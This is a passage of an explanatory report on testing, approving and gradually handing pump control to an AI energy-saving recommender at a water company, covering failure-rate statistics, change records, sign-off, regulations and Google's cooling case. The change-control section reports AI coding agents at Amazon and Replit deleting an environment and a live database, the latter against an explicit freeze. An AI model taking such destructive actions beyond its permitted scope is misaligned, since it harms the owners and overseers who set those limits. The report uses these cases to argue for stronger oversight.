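The rule of three assumes that trials are independent, and the 240 actions probably were not. If the recommender recommends one pump instead of two at 01:00, it will often recommend the same at 01:15 and 01:30, when the reservoir level and demand are nearly the same. Suppose the 240 actions fall into 40 episodes of six. If one action in an episode is safe, the other five probably are too, so the company has closer to 40 independent trials than 240. The bound becomes 3 ÷ 40, or 7.5% per episode.

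There would be about 292 episodes a year, and the record is consistent with up to about 22 of them being bad. If all six settings in each bad episode break a limit, there would be about 130 breaches a year.

Failures cluster in software generally. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe several causes. Conditions may drift into a region that the software handles badly and stay there for a while, or one failure may corrupt the software's memory and cause the next. In their model, λ is the probability that another failure follows a failure. When failures are rare, the model implies an approximate bound of:

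p ≈ 3 ÷ [n × (1 − λ)]

If failures come in runs of six on average, λ is 5/6 and the bound for 240 actions is again 7.5%. A record without failures contains no information about how failures cluster, so the company has to estimate λ from its knowledge of the network, for example from how long a low reservoir takes to recover.

One way to find independent trials is to split the record at points where earlier events no longer affect later ones. Söhnlein and Saglietti do this for an automatic gear control system by looking for sequences of runs whose behaviour does not depend on what came before. The water company could start a new trial each time the reservoir returns to its normal morning level.

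For energy savings, analysts can resample whole episodes or days instead of single readings. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of risks from AI agents that work with files and other office tools, uses this approach to calculate its 95% intervals. It draws 76 source tasks at random, each with all the cases derived from it, and repeats the draw 5,000 times. Resampling does not help when a safety record contains no breaches, because every resample will also contain none.

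### Looking early

Managers will want to see results before the trial ends. If they can also stop the trial as soon as the results look good, a recommender that saves nothing has several opportunities to pass by chance.

Suppose the company counts the pairs of days in which the recommender used less energy than the level rule. A useless recommender wins each pair with a probability of one half, and has a 2.9% chance of winning at least 11 of 14. An impatient manager might also accept five wins out of five, or seven out of eight. Each of these sounds strict, and a useless recommender would meet them only 3.1% and 3.5% of the time. But the chances accumulate:

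| First pass occurs after | Chance for a useless recommender |
|---|---|
| 5 pairs | 3.1% |
| 8 pairs | 2.0% |
| 14 pairs | 1.4% |
| Any of these | 6.5% |

Testing the data two extra times has more than doubled the rate of false passes. If the company tests the accumulated data at the 5% level every day and never sets an end date, a recommender that saves nothing will eventually pass.

Extending a safety test after a breach has a similar effect. If one of the 240 actions breaks a limit, the 3 in the rule of three becomes 4.74, and the upper bound on the breach rate rises from 1.25% to about 2%. Someone is likely to call the breach bad luck and ask for a longer test, a request that Zhao and colleagues also consider for self-driving cars. About 140 more actions without a breach would bring the bound back to 1.25%. But if the company allows this extension, a recommender with a true breach rate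 of 1.25% has a 7.4% chance of passing, compared with 4.9% without it.

The simplest remedy is to fix the end date and judge the result once. If the company needs to check the result three times, it can allow a 1.67% chance of a false pass each time, which keeps the total chance to about 5% at most. Stopping early because of harm cannot cause a false pass, so the company should still watch for harm every day and stop the trial if the zone is in danger.

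### What the test has to cover

"Three months without an incident" is a poor criterion by itself, though companies like to express a trial's length in months. If the recommender differed from the incumbent only 12 times in those months, the company has learned very little about it. Even if none of those 12 actions caused an incident, the 95% upper bound on the chance that any one such action will cause one is about 22%. (The rule of three gives 25%, but it is too rough for so few trials.)

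The same problem can be hidden inside a longer record. If only 12 of the 240 actions took place during the morning peak, the bound for that period is also about 22%, whatever happened at night. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for assessing machine-learning components in vehicles, estimates failure probabilities separately for each driving situation for this sort of reason. The water company could write down minimum coverage in advance:

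| Condition | Possible minimum |
|---|---|
| Daily cycle | 60 independent differing actions in the morning peak, for a bound of 5% |
| Weekly cycle | Whole weeks only, with at least eight weekends |
| Seasons | Four weeks in each season before active control in that season |
| Known failure states | A frozen level sensor, a lost connection and a tripped pump, three times each |

CISA and its co-authors say it is vital to know the states in which an AI system can fail to give accurate results. Repeating a fault three times provides weak evidence about a failure rate, but it would expose a fallback that never starts.

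Waiting for every season takes a year, so the company may want to reuse results from one season in another. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues give a numerical example for a self-driving car moving from winter to summer. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, because difficult scenarios make up 9% of driving scenarios in summer and 14% in winter. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the assessor is 84.4% confident that the car fails in fewer than one summer scenario in 1,000. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises that confidence to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more failure-free summer scenarios would, but further winter scenarios add little.

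Summer is probably the harder season for the pumps, because demand is higher and the reservoir empties faster. The water company could therefore argue for reusing summer results in winter, but hardly the reverse. It would still need to consider problems specific to winter, such as pipes that burst in a frost.

### Harm too rare to test for

The company might accept a few brief losses of pressure a year, but not the recommender emptying the reservoir and leaving thousands of homes without water. If it wants such an event no more than once in 100 years, then by the rule of three it would need 300 years of operation without one to show with 95% confidence that the recommender meets that limit.

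Running the same recommender in 30 similar zones would reduce this to ten years if the zones were independent and nobody updated the model. That is still too long to wait for approval.

Littlewood and Strigini made this argument about software in general. Their paper considers someone with no prior knowledge of a system that has run for a time t₀ without failure. For this observer, the probability that it will run for a further time t without failure is:

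t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

If an observer has only a failure-free record to go on, there is a 50% chance of a failure before that record doubles in length. After 50 failure-free days, the chance of another failure-free year is 50 ÷ (50 + 365), or 12%. For critical aircraft systems, the usual requirement was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. The observer would need a record of a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years, to expect even a 50% chance of another billion.

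Fixing faults as they appear does not remove the difficulty, because testing first finds the faults that cause failures most often. In one command-and-control system, after the 40th failure, the total test time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure. After the 130th, it was 70 times the estimate. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

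A vendor's success at other sites is limited evidence that its next project will succeed. Even if the sites are alike, an observer with no prior knowledge who sees n successes in n projects should put the chance of success in the next at (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After five successes, that is 6/7, which leaves a 14% chance that the sixth site will fail.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at the paper after 20 years, Littlewood and Strigini write that the limit on what anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing its owners can afford. They reject the common reading that the paper set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. They add that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. The water company could simulate 300 years of pumping, about 10.5 million decisions, but the result would depend on whether the simulator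 was right and whether the software judging each outcome caught every failure.

Anyone who claims that a development method makes software safer is also making a claim about how often that software fails. Some safety engineers still object to attaching any probability to design faults, because they think the numbers encourage self-deception. Their concern is reasonable when a vendor quotes a failure rate of one in a billion. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the functional-safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, with the caveat that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

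### Adding what the company already knows

The water company's engineers have already learned something from simulating the pumps, inspecting the log and causing faults on purpose. Bayesian statistics can combine such evidence with a test that had no failures, but it normally requires a prior, a full description of how likely the assessor thinks every possible failure rate is. Few people can honestly supply one, and with no failures in the data, the result depends heavily on the prior's details.

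Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) introduced in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, asks for much less. The assessor might state only a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some target ε. The method then considers every prior that fits this statement and reports the most pessimistic result. After n trials without failure, the confidence that the rate is below p is at least:

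θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

In the worst case, all the favourable belief is exactly at ε and all the doubt is just above p, where a bad system is most likely to pass the test without a failure.

Zhao and colleagues applied this to the claim that self-driving cars cause no more fatal accidents per mile than human drivers. The classical method needs 275 million miles without a fatality. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than people needs only 69 million, while one who is 10% confident needs 476 million.

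For the pumps, let ε be one breach in 10,000 differing actions, and treat the 240 clean actions as independent:

| Starting point | 95% bound per action | Breaches allowed a year |
|---|---|---|
| 90% confident that the target is met | 0.32% | About 6 |
| Rule of three, no prior belief used | 1.25% | About 22 |
| 10% confident that the target is met | 2.1% | About 37 |

The same test can support very different claims depending on the starting figure, so the company has to ask where the 90% came from. If it came from fault tests and a simulator that engineers have checked against the real zone, it may be reasonable. If it came from the vendor's presentation, the result only restates the vendor's opinion as a number. The method also cannot support any claim stricter than ε, however long the test runs.

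Salako and Zhao found that if the assessor has even a small suspicion that the trials are related, a long enough run without failures can lower confidence in the recommender. A very good recommender would produce a clean record, but so would a stuck pressure gauge, and after enough clean months the stuck gauge becomes the more likely explanation. The company can address this problem cheaply by checking the gauge.

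Another reply is to accept that early evidence supports only a small step. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes extending a system's use as safe operation accumulates, while keeping the risk at each stage acceptable. This makes better use of a clean record, but a few months of operation still cannot demonstrate a failure rate of once in 100 years.

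### Protection outside the recommender

If the company cannot show that the recommender will almost never cause serious harm, it should make sure that safety does not depend on the recommender. Littlewood and Strigini cite UK nuclear industry guidelines that told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Plants that need greater reliability have to add separate protection.

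For the reservoir, the protection could be a float switch, wired separately from the recommender, that starts both pumps at a minimum level. Suppose, pessimistically, that each of the 22 breaches a year that the trial could not rule out would otherwise have emptied the reservoir. To keep such events to one in 100 years, the switch must fail no more than about once in 2,200 demands. By the rule of three, demonstrating that takes about 6,600 clean tests. At one a minute on a bench, they would take 110 hours instead of 300 years. (Both figures are 95% bounds, so the confidence that both hold is at least 90%.)

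Bench tests do not cover years of corrosion, so someone has to keep testing the switch after installation. Multiplying the failure probabilities of the switch and the recommender is valid only if they fail independently. If both rely on the same level sensor, one frozen reading can make both fail. Making the switch a second complex program is a poor solution, even if a different team writes it, because both programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, as Littlewood and Strigini note. A simple switch is easier to inspect completely, and engineers may be able to argue that its design contains no faults.

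If a vendor says its recommender already respects the limits, the company should find out how. Su and colleagues sort learning methods for power grids by how firmly they enforce limits. Some methods check or correct every action before it takes effect, and are designed to guarantee hard limits. Others only penalise violations during training, which makes them less likely but does not prevent them. Even the stronger kind relies on a model of the network and on the recommender's own readings, so it does not replace the float switch.

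## Change control and sign-off

Once the water company has its test results and a float switch on the reservoir, someone has to decide whether the recommender may run the pumps. If homes lose water a year later, an investigator will want to know who decided, what they approved and what they knew at the time. Change control is the procedure a company uses to describe, assess, test, approve, carry out and record a change to a live system. A sign-off is a named person's recorded approval of a defined change, based on stated evidence.

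### Granting authority is a change

Many change procedures begin when someone alters equipment or software, but the switch to active control may alter neither. In Kelvin's industrial software, a pump goes from open loop to closed loop when someone changes its mode. The recommender's version, files and network connections would be the same before and after.

An error has different consequences, though, because no operator can stop a bad proposal before it reaches the pumps. A single approval has replaced the 35,040 decisions operators would otherwise make in a year.

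The company may also hand over more control than it intended. For example, accepted proposals might reach the pumps through an account that can also open and close valves. This hardly matters in advisory mode, because an operator sees every command first. In active control, a software fault could move a valve that the recommender was never meant to operate.

The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers at Amazon Web Services had let an AI coding agent called Kiro make changes in December 2025. The agent deleted an environment in order to rebuild it, which interrupted one service for 13 hours. A second person would normally have had to approve such a change, but the agent had an engineer's permissions and could act without that approval. Amazon called this user error, because the engineer's access was broader than it should have been, and said any tool could have caused it.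 If that is right, nobody had decided to let the agent delete the environment. Amazon then made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, a customer who had told it to make no changes. The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had access to the database. Replit's chief executive then announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent could plan but not act. The incident did not involve pumps or power lines, but the company's remedy was to restrict what the agent could do without someone else's agreement.

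### A change record for the pumps

A completed record for the water company might contain these entries:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and configuration | Version 4.2 and its file checksum; sensor map and limits file of 3 August; remote updates disabled |
| Authority granted | Start and stop two pumps in one zone, with the same 2.6 m minimum planned level as in the trial; no access to valves |
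| Tested envelope | 14 of 20 combinations of demand and temperature, in spring and early summer |
| Evidence | 112-day trial passed; earlier 28-day trial failed |
| Gaps in the evidence | No autumn or winter; no hot day with very high demand |
| Open assumptions | Operators will notice a burst main as quickly as they do now (unchecked) |
| Hazard assessment | Low pressure, overflow and pump wear; float switch guards against an empty reservoir |
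| Fallback test | Nine faults caused on purpose, with a successful takeover each time, from levels down to 2.4 m |
| Rollback triggers | Level below 2.4 m; level reading 20 cm away from the level calculated from flows; forecast outside the envelope |
| Monitoring owner | The shift manager on duty, named on the rota |
| Expiry date | 21 September |

A version number alone does not identify what the company tested, because the recommender's behaviour also depends on its limits and on the file that links each reading to a sensor. Someone could swap two pumps in that file without changing the version number. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to get explicit details of a product's AI features from the vendor and to keep control over disabling them. They also want vendors to disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice, and the company should attach these disclosures to the record.

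The authority entry needs to name an action, a piece of equipment and a limit, because "active control of the zone" could be read in many ways. The limits should match those in the trial. If the reservoir could fall to 2.2 m during the trial but the approval sets a minimum of 2.6 m, the company has measured the saving for a controller with a wider operating range than the one it is approving.

The company needs a way to detect when conditions fall outside the envelope, as well as a list of the tested conditions. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) cites ISO 21448, a safety standard with a similar concept called the operational design domain. The standard emphasises defining this range, detecting when the system has left it and triggering a safe fallback. At the water company, software would have to compare the demand and temperature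 forecasts with the 14 tested combinations every 15 minutes.

The evidence entry includes a failure. In the 28-day trial, the recommender missed the pass marks for both energy and low pressure. The company then fixed the length of a new trial at 112 days and left the old results out of the calculation. The average saving was again 40 kWh a day with the same variation, but there were now 56 pairs of days:

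lower bound on the saving = 40 − 1.67 × 60 ÷ √56 ≈ 27 kWh a day

In the second trial, the average saving exceeds the 20 kWh needed to cover the licence fee, although it is still half of what the vendor promised. The recommender also passed on low pressure this time. Someone who saw only the second trial would think the recommender had passed at the first attempt. Signers should know how many attempts there were, because each one gives a useless recommender another chance to pass by luck.

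A gap is a condition for which the company has no measurements, such as winter. An open assumption is something the approval relies on, whether or not anyone has checked it. The assumption that operators will notice a burst main is easy to miss because it concerns people. Operators who choose pump settings look at the zone often and may notice a sudden fall in pressure, but they may look less often once the recommender chooses the settings.

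The hazard assessment should cover both wrong actions and failures to act. If the recommender runs the pumps for too long, the reservoir overflows. If it fails to start them, pressure falls, fire hydrants run short of water and dirty groundwater may enter leaking pipes. Frequent starts wear out the motors, which is less urgent but more likely.

Testing the fallback can reveal faults it doesn't cover, which are easy to miss on paper. The nine faults were three lost connections, three tripped pumps and three frozen level sensors. The level rule can take over when a connection drops, but it doesn't help when the level sensor freezes, because it reads the same sensor and would also leave the pumps off. For that fault, an operator has to read a second gauge and run the pumps by hand. The record should name the right fallback for each trigger.

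The triggers need numbers so that nobody has to debate them on a night shift. With the pumps off and normal demand, a frozen level reading would set off the 20 cm trigger after about an hour, long before the reservoir reached its minimum. The monitoring owner has to be a person on duty with the authority to switch the recommender off, not a vendor's dashboard or "the operations team".

The recommender's authority expires after about seven weeks, which seems short after a 16-week trial. But without an expiry date, it would still be running the pumps in January based on results from spring and early summer.

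Investigators must also be able to find the right logs from the record. CISA and its partners recommend logging an AI system's decisions under an identity distinct from those of people and other machines. If the recommender's commands appear under an operator's name, investigators won't be able to tell which of the two stopped a pump. Al-Refai and colleagues also recommend tamper-evident logs and versioned policies.

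### Who signs, and what each signature means

| Signer | What the signer attests |
|---|---|
| Head of network operations | Every shift can run the zone without the recommender and has practised taking over |
| Safety engineer | The hazard assessment is complete, and the float switch works without the recommender |
| Security engineer | The recommender's account can do what the record lists and nothing more |
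| Independent reviewer | The pass marks predate the trial, and the raw logs support the reported results |
| Asset owner | The benefit justifies the remaining risk, including the listed gaps and unchecked assumptions |

The asset owner, the manager accountable for the pumps and reservoir, makes the decision, but any of the other four signatories can block it. Each signs a statement that he or she can personally check, because if all five signed "I approve this change", each could reasonably assume that one of the others had checked the float switch.

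The agencies give a similar list of people who should take part in governing AI: senior leadership, specialists in the equipment and in AI, cybersecurity staff and, where needed, vendors. The list does not include anyone independent of the project, although the agencies do recommend regular audits. ISACA, an association for IT auditors and governance specialists, warns of "a governance gap waiting to surface" when data scientists approve a model that the engineers who own the process never review.

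Independence matters most when reviewing the evidence. The vendor wants a sale and the project team has spent a year on the trial, so neither should sign as the independent reviewer, but both should supply data and answer the reviewer's questions. The reviewer should recalculate the saving from the raw logs, which might take a few days. A small company with nobody suitable on its staff could ask an engineer from a neighbouring water company, or pay a consultant whose fee does not depend on the conclusion.

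### Two rules for power grids

NERC's CIP-010 standard covers configuration changes to important computer systems on the North American bulk power grid. Version 4 requires grid companies to keep a baseline of each system's operating system, installed software, open network ports and security patches. They must authorise and document any change that departs from the baseline. For the systems with the highest potential impact, they must also test such changes before putting them into production, and record any differences between the test and production environments and how they allowed for them.

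That last requirement would suit the pump recommender very well. A record of differences might note that the simulated reservoir has a perfect level sensor, or that the spare controller has no radio link. The trigger suits it less well, because a switch to active control that leaves software, ports and patches unchanged does not depart from the baseline. The tests check whether security controls still work, so a recommender that would drain the reservoir could still pass them.

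FERC, the federal energy regulator, approved a set of revised security standards on 19 March 2026 that take effect in 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). They include a fifth version of CIP-010. Its final draft, NERC's *Cyber Security — Configuration Change Management and Vulnerability Assessments* (2024), drops the baseline and requires companies to authorise changes that alter the behaviour of certain security controls. Companies would probably have to authorise giving the recommender a new route into the control network, but might not have to authorise letting it act through a route it already has.

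Under the draft, a record that approves a system to make changes automatically also counts as evidence of authorisation. These are changes to computer systems, such as software patches, rather than commands to pumps. But the water company has the same problem, because one approval covers thousands of later actions, and the draft gives little guidance on how much evidence that approval needs.

NERC's PRC-012 standard is closer to the water company's decision. It governs remedial action schemes, which automatically respond to predetermined grid conditions, such as the loss of a line, with actions such as disconnecting a generator. *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023) requires the owner to submit a new or functionally modified scheme for review before putting it into service. The reliability coordinator, which oversees the grid across a wide area, has four calendar months to review it unless the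 parties agree on another schedule. The owner must resolve every reliability issue the coordinator raises and obtain its approval.

NERC counts any change to the actions a scheme is designed to initiate as a functional modification, so giving a scheme new authority requires a review even if the hardware stays the same. The reviewers check what would happen if the scheme acted when it should not, or failed to act when it should, and whether it would interfere with other automatic controls. NERC assigns the review to the reliability coordinator partly because the coordinator is less likely to have a stake in the scheme. NERC also recognises that a scheme installed for economic advantage can create risks its owner does not see, and this could easily apply to an energy-saving recommender.

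The standard has a lighter category, called limited impact. A scheme qualifies only if neither a false operation nor a failure to operate could contribute to serious instability or cascading outages. Eligibility therefore depends on the worst the scheme could do, regardless of its record. Rogers's risk algorithm had no such safeguard and lowered its ratings after successful changes.

A typical recommender would not fall under PRC-012, because it adjusts settings all day instead of waiting for a predetermined condition. Some of the standard's rules would also be impractical to apply to it. For example, owners must analyse each operation of a scheme within 120 days, but a recommender may act 96 times a day. The company would instead have to analyse a sample of the recommender's actions, along with every action that preceded a trigger.

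### Rules for chemical plants and air traffic

The US process-safety standard, 29 CFR 1910.119, applies to plants that handle large amounts of highly hazardous chemicals. Employers must manage changes to chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures and facilities, except for "replacements in kind". Before a change, they must address its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any changes to operating procedures, how long it will last and who must authorise it. They must also inform and train affected workers before start-up.

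This covers changes to procedures, so it fits a recommender better than CIP-010 does. If an operator stops approving each setting, the procedure has changed, even if the software is identical. The required time period is similar to the expiry date in the pump record.

A separate pre-startup safety review applies to new facilities, and to modified ones when the change is large enough to require new process safety information. The review confirms, among other things, that equipment meets its design specifications, operating and emergency procedures are adequate and in place, and training is complete. The evidence requirements are weak for a recommender, because an employer could address the "technical basis" with a vendor's brochure and the standard does not require an independent reviewer.

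In European air traffic management, Regulation (EU) 2017/373 applies to changes in a "functional system", which it defines as a combination of procedures, people and equipment, including software. Moving a decision from a controller to a program therefore changes the system, even if the program stays the same. The provider notifies its national authority, which decides whether to review the change. If the authority reviews it, the change cannot enter service without approval.

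An air traffic services provider must give assurance, through a complete, documented and valid argument, that the change will meet its safety criteria and continue to meet them. It must also specify what it will monitor afterwards to show this remains true. Of the four sets of rules, this is the best for the water company to copy, but also the most expensive to follow. A learned model makes a valid argument harder to write because engineers cannot simply inspect its rules. The company could keep the argument short by relying on the float switch for the worst outcome and on the trial for the rest.

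### The December 2025 joint guidance

None of these rules was written for AI recommenders. In December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC, with seven partner agencies, published guidance that covers AI recommenders, but it is voluntary.

The agencies' guidance sets out an order for testing. Operators start on infrastructure built for tests, where crude simulations allow quick changes. As the system matures, they move to more realistic systems that are still separate from production, including ones with real hardware in the loop. They should move the AI system into production only after sufficient testing on those systems. The agencies describe this step as being "for additional testing", so the first weeks of live running are still part of the test.

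For the pumps, the stages could be a simulated reservoir on a laptop, then a spare pump controller connected to the simulation, and then the live zone. Observation-only mode does not quite fit this order, because the recommender reads production data but cannot affect production. The agencies prefer designs that push data out of the control network without giving the AI system lasting access to that network. The company could follow that advice by running the recommender on a copy of the live readings well before the third stage.

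The sequence is useful only if operators must meet set criteria before moving from one stage to the next. Otherwise, they could finish it in a week and learn very little at each stage.

For more passive AI systems, the agencies suggest feeding recommendations into the existing change management process. This works for their example, a system that predicts when equipment will need maintenance, because there is time to review a work order to replace a bearing next month. It would not work for 96 pump settings a day, which would take 16 hours at ten minutes of paperwork each. The company would need to approve a class of routine settings in advance, with limits, and send only unusual proposals through the full process. But approving settings in advance amounts to active control, so it needs the full record.

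### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It is uncertain whether the pump recommender falls into this category. The Act defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function or whose failure or malfunction endangers health, safety or property. The recommender is meant to save energy, which is not a safety function, but its failure could leave hydrants without pressure.

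A recital, which explains the law without adding rules, suggests a narrower reading. It describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect people or the infrastructure but are not necessary for it to function, and gives water-pressure monitoring as an example. On that reading, an AI system that watches for dangerous pressure is high-risk, while one that runs the pumps to save electricity may not be, which would be odd because the second can do more damage. A good independent float switch would strengthen the company's argument that a failure of the recommender does not endanger anyone.

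If the recommender is high-risk under the Act, its provider needs a risk management system, technical documentation, automatic logging and a design that allows human oversight. The company that uses it must assign that oversight to competent people and monitor how it operates. In this category, the provider assesses its own compliance without an outside certification body, so the Act would not provide the independent sign-off.

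The high-risk duties apply from 2 August 2026 under the 2024 text. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them for this category until 2 December 2027 at the latest. The company's change record should state how its lawyers classify the recommender and which date they are using.

### The Optus emergency-call outage

On 18 September 2025, a firewall upgrade at the Australian telecom company Optus blocked calls to the emergency number, Triple Zero, in several states for almost 14 hours. Of 605 attempted calls, 455 failed. Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage* reports that the outage has been linked to multiple deaths. No AI was involved, but Optus and its contractor Nokia had a change request, a written procedure, peer reviews and a risk rating, and all of them failed.

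In December 2025, Optus published an independent review led by Kerry Schott. According to an account of the review by the trade newsletter CommsDay, republished by TelSoc, the six previous upgrades to firewalls of this type had left the equipment connected. For this upgrade, an Optus engineer decided to isolate it "to err on the side of caution". Isolation is safe only if someone diverts the traffic first, and the change request did not make this clear.

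Nokia then chose a procedure from 2022 that did not automatically include the diversion, although staff had used a newer one at the same exchange weeks before. Three peer reviews missed the problem. Nokia rated the work as urgent and "no impact", so it skipped a deeper engineering review. The senior change board did not review the change either, because the equipment was not flagged as high risk.

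After staff locked the gateway, ordinary calls took another route but most emergency calls did not. Nokia dismissed an early alert as a side effect of the planned work. Later checks showed call failures rising, but nobody noticed. Optus monitored emergency calls as a national total, which hid the failures in individual states. It tested Triple Zero calls only after an ambulance service contacted it at 1:31 p.m. At 2:20 p.m., Nokia received the instruction to unlock the gateway, and service returned within minutes.

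The rollback was therefore quick and it worked, but Optus had no trigger for using it and no one responsible for monitoring. A test call to Triple Zero straight after the gateway was locked would probably have revealed the fault. On average, about 32 emergency calls failed in each hour that the fault went unnoticed.

Schott attributed the mistakes to a lack of care and of "disciplined adherence to procedure". Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a critique by a software engineer, objects that the engineers followed the selected and reviewed procedure exactly as written. It criticises Schott's review for not finding out why people chose that procedure or why three reviewers saw nothing wrong with it.

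The critique is persuasive on its central point. Following the approved document more strictly on the night would not have helped, because the document was wrong. The reviewers needed to ask a question that would have exposed the missing step, such as "Which route will an emergency call take once the gateway is locked?" The critique goes too far, however, in saying that none of the ten listed mistakes was a failure to follow the process, since some engineers had skipped meetings meant to assess the work's impact.

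Legal action over the 2025 Optus outage is ongoing. SBS News' *ACMA sues Optus over 2025 network outage and failed Triple Zero calls* (2026) reported on 30 July 2026 that the Australian communications regulator had taken Optus to court.

### When sign-off becomes a formality

An engineer at the water company might conclude from the Optus case that signatures are useless, because people sign whatever they are given and a long record with five names on it can create false confidence. The engineer would be largely right about how sign-off often works, and adding more reviewers is a poor way to fix it.

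Suppose a careful reviewer has a 70% chance of spotting a missing step. Three such reviewers working independently would all miss it only 2.7% of the time. But if each relaxes because two others are checking, and the chance of spotting it falls to 30% each, all three would miss it 34% of the time (0.7³), slightly more often than one careful reviewer working alone (30%). If they also share a blind spot, such as never having seen this type of firewall isolated, they are even more likely to all miss it.

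Giving each signer a different statement to check removes some of this effect. The company can also measure how well its reviewers catch errors. It might plant an error in each of ten draft records a year, such as a fallback that depends on the failed sensor, and remove it before anyone acts on the record. Finding nine of the ten would be evidence that the reviews work, while finding only three would show that the process needs to change before the company relies on it. The number of refusals is harder to interpret, because a board that has approved all 200 changes it reviewed may have received 200 good applications.

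Reviewers also need to be able to say no without suffering for it. Schott suggested that poor morale in the contractor's offshore operations might discourage staff from challenging errors. Optus's chairman has since announced financial penalties and, in some cases, dismissal for staff held accountable. Penalties may make people read more carefully, but they may also make them less willing to report that they signed something they did not understand, which the company most needs to know.

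A demanding process also gives staff a reason to classify changes as minor. At Optus, a "no impact" rating was enough to bypass the engineers most likely to object. The water company should not let the people who want a change choose its rating, and should give every grant of active control the highest impact rating, however well the trial went.

The company can also make the control software enforce part of the record. The software would not enter active control unless the model's checksum matches the approved one, the expiry date has not passed and two people have entered their approvals. This check would not assess the quality of the evidence, but it would stop someone from switching modes in a few seconds at a screen. ISACA also advises against treating a risk assessment as a one-time sign-off, and an approval that automatically expires on 21 September forces someone to review the assessment.

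## Handing over control in limited, reversible steps

The signed record limits what the recommender may do before 21 September, but the company does not have to hand over all of that control on the first day. During the trial, operators watched the recommender and could step in. In active control they turn to other work, and nobody has yet measured how the zone runs when they are not watching. The company can reduce the risk by starting where an unnoticed mistake would do the least harm.

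The recommender first takes control of the pumps at night. Customers draw about 208 m³ an hour in the morning peak and perhaps 50 m³ an hour at 02:00. If the recommender wrongly stops both pumps, the reservoir level falls by 42 cm an hour in the peak but by only 10 cm an hour at night.

### Dividing up the authority

The company can divide authority by asset, time of day, type of action, and the size and speed of changes. A seven-week handover might look like this:

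| Step | The recommender acts alone on | An operator still confirms | Measured before going further |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (two weeks) | One pump, 22:00 to 05:00 | Every other setting | Share of commands the pump carried out; level at 05:00 compared with the recommender's plan |
| 2 (two weeks) | Both pumps, 22:00 to 05:00 | Every daytime setting | Pump starts per night; time the night shift needs to take over in a drill |
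| 3 (three weeks) | Both pumps at all hours, except for stops in the morning peak | Stopping a pump between 05:00 and 09:00 | Minutes of low pressure; takeover times on every shift; number of returns to the level rule |

The recommender may also change only one pump every 15 minutes. If each pump delivers 120 m³ an hour, one wrong 15-minute stop reduces delivery by 30 m³, or 6 cm of water.

The company has to decide what happens when nobody responds to a proposal that needs confirmation. If the recommender proposes stopping a pump during peak demand and nobody confirms, the pump should keep running until the reservoir's high-level limit stops it, because leaving homes without water is worse than filling the reservoir.

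A fortnight without a breach is weak evidence of how rarely the recommender fails. Step 1 covers 392 quarter-hours, and if the recommender departs from the level rule in 5% of them, it takes about 20 differing actions. Even if none of these causes a breach, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 15% per action on the breach rate. Evidence on failure rates therefore has to come from the 112-day trial. The early steps can reveal problems that the trial could not, such as an alarm that nobody on the night shift hears, while there is still plenty of time to correct them.

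The telecom standards body 3GPP already allows this kind of division in its policy specification for self-organizing networks. A network operator can decide case by case whether an open-loop function needs confirmation before it acts. A function that doesn't need confirmation is in active control, even if it is labelled open-loop. The operator can also let a function move phone users from a crowded cell to its neighbour but prohibit the reverse move. For functions that reshape a cell's coverage, the operator can prepare several configurations and let the function switch between them. The water company could similarly approve four or five night-time pumping schedules and let the recommender choose only from those.

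### Google's data-centre cooling

The best-known move from advice to direct control took place in Google's data centres. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, July 2016) announced a system that recommended cooling settings. Google tested it on a live data centre by turning the recommendations on and off, and published a graph of a typical day. It reported using 40% less energy for cooling, a 15% cut in the overhead energy that a data centre uses beyond its computers. Turning the recommendations on and off is a good way to measure their effect, but one typical day is a small sample to publish.

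The data centre operators learned from the AI's recommendations, for example that spreading the cooling load over more equipment saved energy. But carrying out the recommendations by hand took too much effort and supervision, so they asked whether they could get similar savings without the manual work. Gamble and Gao (2018) report in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that by August 2018 the AI was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres.

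Every five minutes, the system collected readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and from the combinations that met its safety limits, the system chose the one with the lowest predicted use.

Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards. The AI discards actions it has low confidence in. It checks the rest against limits the operators set, and the local control system checks them again against its own limits. The system monitors continuously for violations, and the cloud software stays in constant contact with the building. If the AI breaks a limit, control passes automatically to a neutral state, with a smooth transfer to prevent sudden changes. The older rules remain available as a backup, and operators can override the AI at any time.

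Google also restricted the AI to a narrower operating range than it might have used. Gamble and Gao acknowledge that this gave up some energy savings for safety and reliability. They say Google would widen the range as the technology matured.

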